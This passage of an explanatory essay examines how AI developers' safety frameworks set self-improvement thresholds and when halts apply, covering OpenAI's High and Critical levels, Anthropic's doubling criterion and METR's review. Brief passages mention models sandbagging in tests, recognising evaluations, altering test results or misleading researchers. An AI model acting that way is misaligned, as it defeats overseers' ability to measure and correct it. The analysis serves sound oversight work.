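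Some forecasts expected progress too soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. According to Redwood Research's post, it didn't, though the case is somewhat complicated. Greenblatt had also seen reasonably strong arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical trend. Todd finds that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and that things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

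His comparison also relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to score. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So forecasters who underestimate how fast a proxy such as revenue rises don't necessarily underestimate everything they expect to follow from it.

Past forecasts support using wider intervals for proxies and putting more probability on fast progress than most forecasters did. Judgements about what proxy value is enough for self-sustaining acceleration remain untested, because no such forecast has come due. They rest on less evidence than forecasts of benchmark scores, some of which were wrong by more than three years. An interval for the threshold that is only a year or two wide therefore needs more support than a steep trend.

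### Updating too far on one report

Forecasters who have just been too slow may be tempted to overcorrect. Much of November's change in forecasts came from a single, heavily redacted assessment of one company. The forecasters who changed their estimates also read one another's work (Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments), so their forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

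Much of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate being correct. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If that was the true figure and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.3/1.06, or about 1.23, well inside the range Greenblatt had expected. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, at the top of his range.

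Suppose that before the assessment came out, a forecaster gave a 15% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. They now think there is a 60% chance that the assessment's central estimate is about right. They would raise their forecast to 60% if it is, and keep it at 15% otherwise. Their new forecast is therefore 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15%, or 42%. This is a large increase, but smaller than the rise to 60% they would make if they treated the estimate as certain.

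How far a forecaster should move a date also depends on what they already believed. Mowshowitz argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' statements seriously. Anthropic's own figure of at least 1.5 had come out about six weeks before METR's assessment. Forecasters who believed it had little reason to move their dates by years when METR's figure was 1.9, while those who had distrusted it learned more, because METR had seen the internal data.

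Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He says a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events won't happen in 2027, or if it depends on them happening then and has no fallback.

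## How do developers' safety rules deal with a threshold nobody can locate?

Because nobody could tell when the threshold had been reached, AI companies base their rules on something easier to observe, such as how much AI helps their researchers or how fast their models improve. They promise to take precautions when that measure reaches a set level. They call this level a threshold too, but it only marks where their precautions start. Self-improvement might become self-sustaining well before that point, well after it, or never.

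### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The only safeguard OpenAI lists for this level is tighter security. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity, by contrast, also needs safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

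OpenAI explains that reaching its High threshold suggests self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the next threshold, Critical, will require. High therefore serves partly as a safety margin before Critical.

A model reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is AI producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified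 safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity includes the same halt, and it has already affected development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in that field. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. By 17 November it had released two newer models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity. The Critical level led to delays and stronger safeguards, but development continued. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording on self-improvement may change.

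### Anthropic's doubling and Google DeepMind's two levels

Anthropic's criterion is a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, the company describes the danger more broadly as AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams. Anthropic considered this plausible as soon as early 2027. The criterion defines "dramatically" as a factor of two, so the rule depends on observed speed-up, as does OpenAI's lagging indicator, which uses a factor of five.

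Anthropic argues in published risk reports that the danger from automated research is very low. A model that met the criterion would make that case harder to defend.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combined both kinds of rule. One level covered AI whose use substantially speeds up AI progress, and another covered AI that could fully automate the work of a Google research team at a similar cost. The framework called for tighter security at both levels. According to therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2026 that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, but this remark doesn't show whether the speed-up was substantial.

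### When a speed-up comes too late

A rule based on observed speed-up can't apply until the speed-up has happened. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, makes this objection to OpenAI's lagging indicator. Suppose progress jumps to five times its normal pace and stays there for six months. The company makes two and a half years' worth of normal progress before the rule applies, which the post rounds up to about three. If the pace instead climbs steadily from one to five times normal over a year, the company makes three years' worth of progress during the climb and another two and a half during the six-month wait, for a total of five and a half.

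The delay matters more if the loop sustains itself. In the earlier example with r = 2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and the sixth is the first to take less than a fifth of that time. After six months at that pace or faster, software has doubled ten times in total and is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. A rule that required only twice the original pace for six months would apply after three doublings, when software was eight times as efficient.

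A fivefold rule might also never apply. If each doubling takes at least three months, as assumed earlier, the pace never exceeds four times the original, yet software still becomes a thousand times as efficient.

Such rules can also apply when the loop is not self-sustaining. In the reactor analogy, a lasting doubling of pace needs a k of only 0.5, and a lasting fivefold speed-up needs 0.8. The rules still make sense in these cases, because OpenAI's stated worry about the Critical level is that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than its oversight could identify them, which could happen even if progress would not continue without more chips.

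Progress is also hard to measure. The LessWrong post notes that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". It also cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement uncertainty. That seems too strong, because the ends of the interval differ by a factor of only about three, but the objection is serious for a rule that depends on a factor of two.

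### When full automation is too late

OpenAI's leading indicator can be met before any speed-up, but only by AI that is better at research than the best people. That is a higher bar than the usual upper bound on the threshold, which is AI that matches the best people. The forecaster in the earlier examples put 60% of the probability below that bound, so on that forecast AI would more likely than not cross the threshold before it met the indicator.

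The same gap affects public reassurances. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". This can be true even if the loop already sustains itself with people doing part of the work.

A rule based on capability could be set lower, and a company could apply it before using a model widely, but it would still depend on the model showing in tests what it can do. OpenAI has reported that its newest Astra model shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated. If a model deliberately does worse in tests, which is known as sandbagging, a capability rule will also apply late. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

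### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR raised the problem of full automation in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report from February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

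One of its main criticisms was that the argument overlooked how AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers does little to answer that concern, because a model that makes them much faster could also contribute to the danger.

METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Besides the problems with sample size and framing, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR recommended a larger and better-designed survey, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

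METR still accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May it had more evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Relying on this later evidence was reasonable for a model that had already been in use for several months. It is less helpful for a new model, since a lack of reports means little until people have had time to use the model.

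### Have any models met the criteria?

OpenAI has rated a model High in self-improvement. In July 2026, it reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of its three new models reached that level. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks.) It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level and that Sol, released alongside it, does not. OpenAI describes Astra as its first externally released model to reach High, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

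In OpenAI's five tests, the models had to work out why research experiments had failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a model that was already trained, and build models from competition data. In the third test, according to therandomarchivist, Astra cut training time by an average of 43%, making training 1.75 times as fast, and Sol cut it by 15%, making it 1.17 times as fast. OpenAI defines High by the effect on every researcher at the company, which none of the tests measures directly, so someone still has to judge whether the scores mean a model has reached High.

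Mowshowitz notes that Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. A forecaster who followed only that index would have seen little difference between a model that reached High and one that didn't.

OpenAI went beyond the single safeguard in its framework by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment during internal training and evaluation. It warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, yet undermine the safety measures for later models.

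Anthropic's case is less clear. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that after METR published its November assessment, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the line for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy. In early December 2026, the claim that Anthropic had met its criterion therefore rested on her reading, not on a finding by the company.

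METR's figures don't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. Its estimate is 1.9, with an interval that roughly implies a 40% chance that the true value is above 2. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase lowers the figure to about 1.6. But the comparison starts in March 2024. If progress between then and October 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as in earlier years, the recent pace is almost three times the older one. For a doubling to work as a rule, a company has to decide on the starting period, how to count AI's share and how long an increase must last to be "sustained" before the measurements come in.

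### Who decides?

OpenAI and Anthropic each judge whether their own models have met their criteria, although both would lose money by halting. The LessWrong post argues that independent bodies should decide. It notes that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reported tests by outside organisations in every tracked category except self-improvement.

The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading AI conference. Assuming the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the post estimated that this was about two years away. This rule is far more definite than OpenAI's, but METR trusts its estimates only up to 16 hours. Unless someone builds much longer tasks first, the rule would depend on a number that nobody can measure well.

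Competition can also weaken a rule. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the reduction publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The LessWrong post calls this an "escape hatch". The provision has some justification, since a halt by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue, but it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

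### How large a margin?

A forecaster who can't locate the threshold has to allow for an early crossing, so precautions should start some way below the level where a crossing seems most likely. The earlier forecaster spreads 60% of the probability evenly between present AI, at 0, and the best human researchers, at 100. For this forecaster, the chance that precautions come after the crossing is 60% if they start at 100, 30% if they start at 50, and 12% if they start at 20.

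The margin also has to cover preparation time. If a company needs a year to build its safeguards and AI gains ten points a year, the company must start at least ten points before it needs the safeguards. If AI's help doubles the pace, the margin has to be twenty points, and at five times the pace it has to be fifty.

A margin is worth having if it prevents more harm than the burden it imposes. Suppose that an unprepared crossing would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a year of some precaution would halve the harm from a crossing in that year. The wide curve in the earlier worked example gave a 4.6% chance of a crossing within ten points, or one year, so the precaution would prevent 23 units of harm on average. The narrow curve gave a chance of 1 in 32,000, so the precaution would prevent about 0.016 units. Although the two curves have nearly the same median, a precaution with a burden of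 10 units is worth taking only under the wide one, and a burden of 50 units would be too high under either.

Halting development has far greater downsides than better security or outside testing, because it delays whatever good the AI would have done and may give the lead to a less careful rival. A halt could also be unnecessary. A rule strict enough to stop Opus 4.6 would have stopped a model whose risk METR considered very low, even though METR had criticised the evidence. And a halt doesn't reveal where the threshold is. A company that stops at 20 when the threshold is at 80 must either stay there indefinitely or resume with much the same uncertainty, unless it has used the time to improve its safeguards.

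People who favour an early halt can accept that it has all these drawbacks and still disagree about the size of the harm. If an unprepared crossing would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the same precaution prevents 230 units on average and is worth 50 under the same forecast. Mowshowitz thinks that if self-improvement takes off as fast as the naive extrapolations suggest, it would probably kill everyone. Someone who shares that view should want a wide margin even if the chance of an early crossing is small. A critic who wants a narrower margin has to argue that the harm would be smaller, that the halt wouldn't prevent it, or that an early crossing is much less likely than the wide forecast implies.

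A comment on the LessWrong post gives a political reason for a later red line. The commenter would ideally pause now, but thinks people will accept a future line more readily than one that applies today. This may be right, but a later line also leaves more room for AI development to cross the threshold before it reaches the line.

Mowshowitz's test is that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can make a dramatic difference to when things happen. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he wants more time. In case the crossing comes early, a company needs to have its security, monitoring and outside evaluators in place beforehand and to know how it would carry out a halt. In case it comes late, the company must be able to sustain its precautions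 for years, and any halt needs conditions for ending it.
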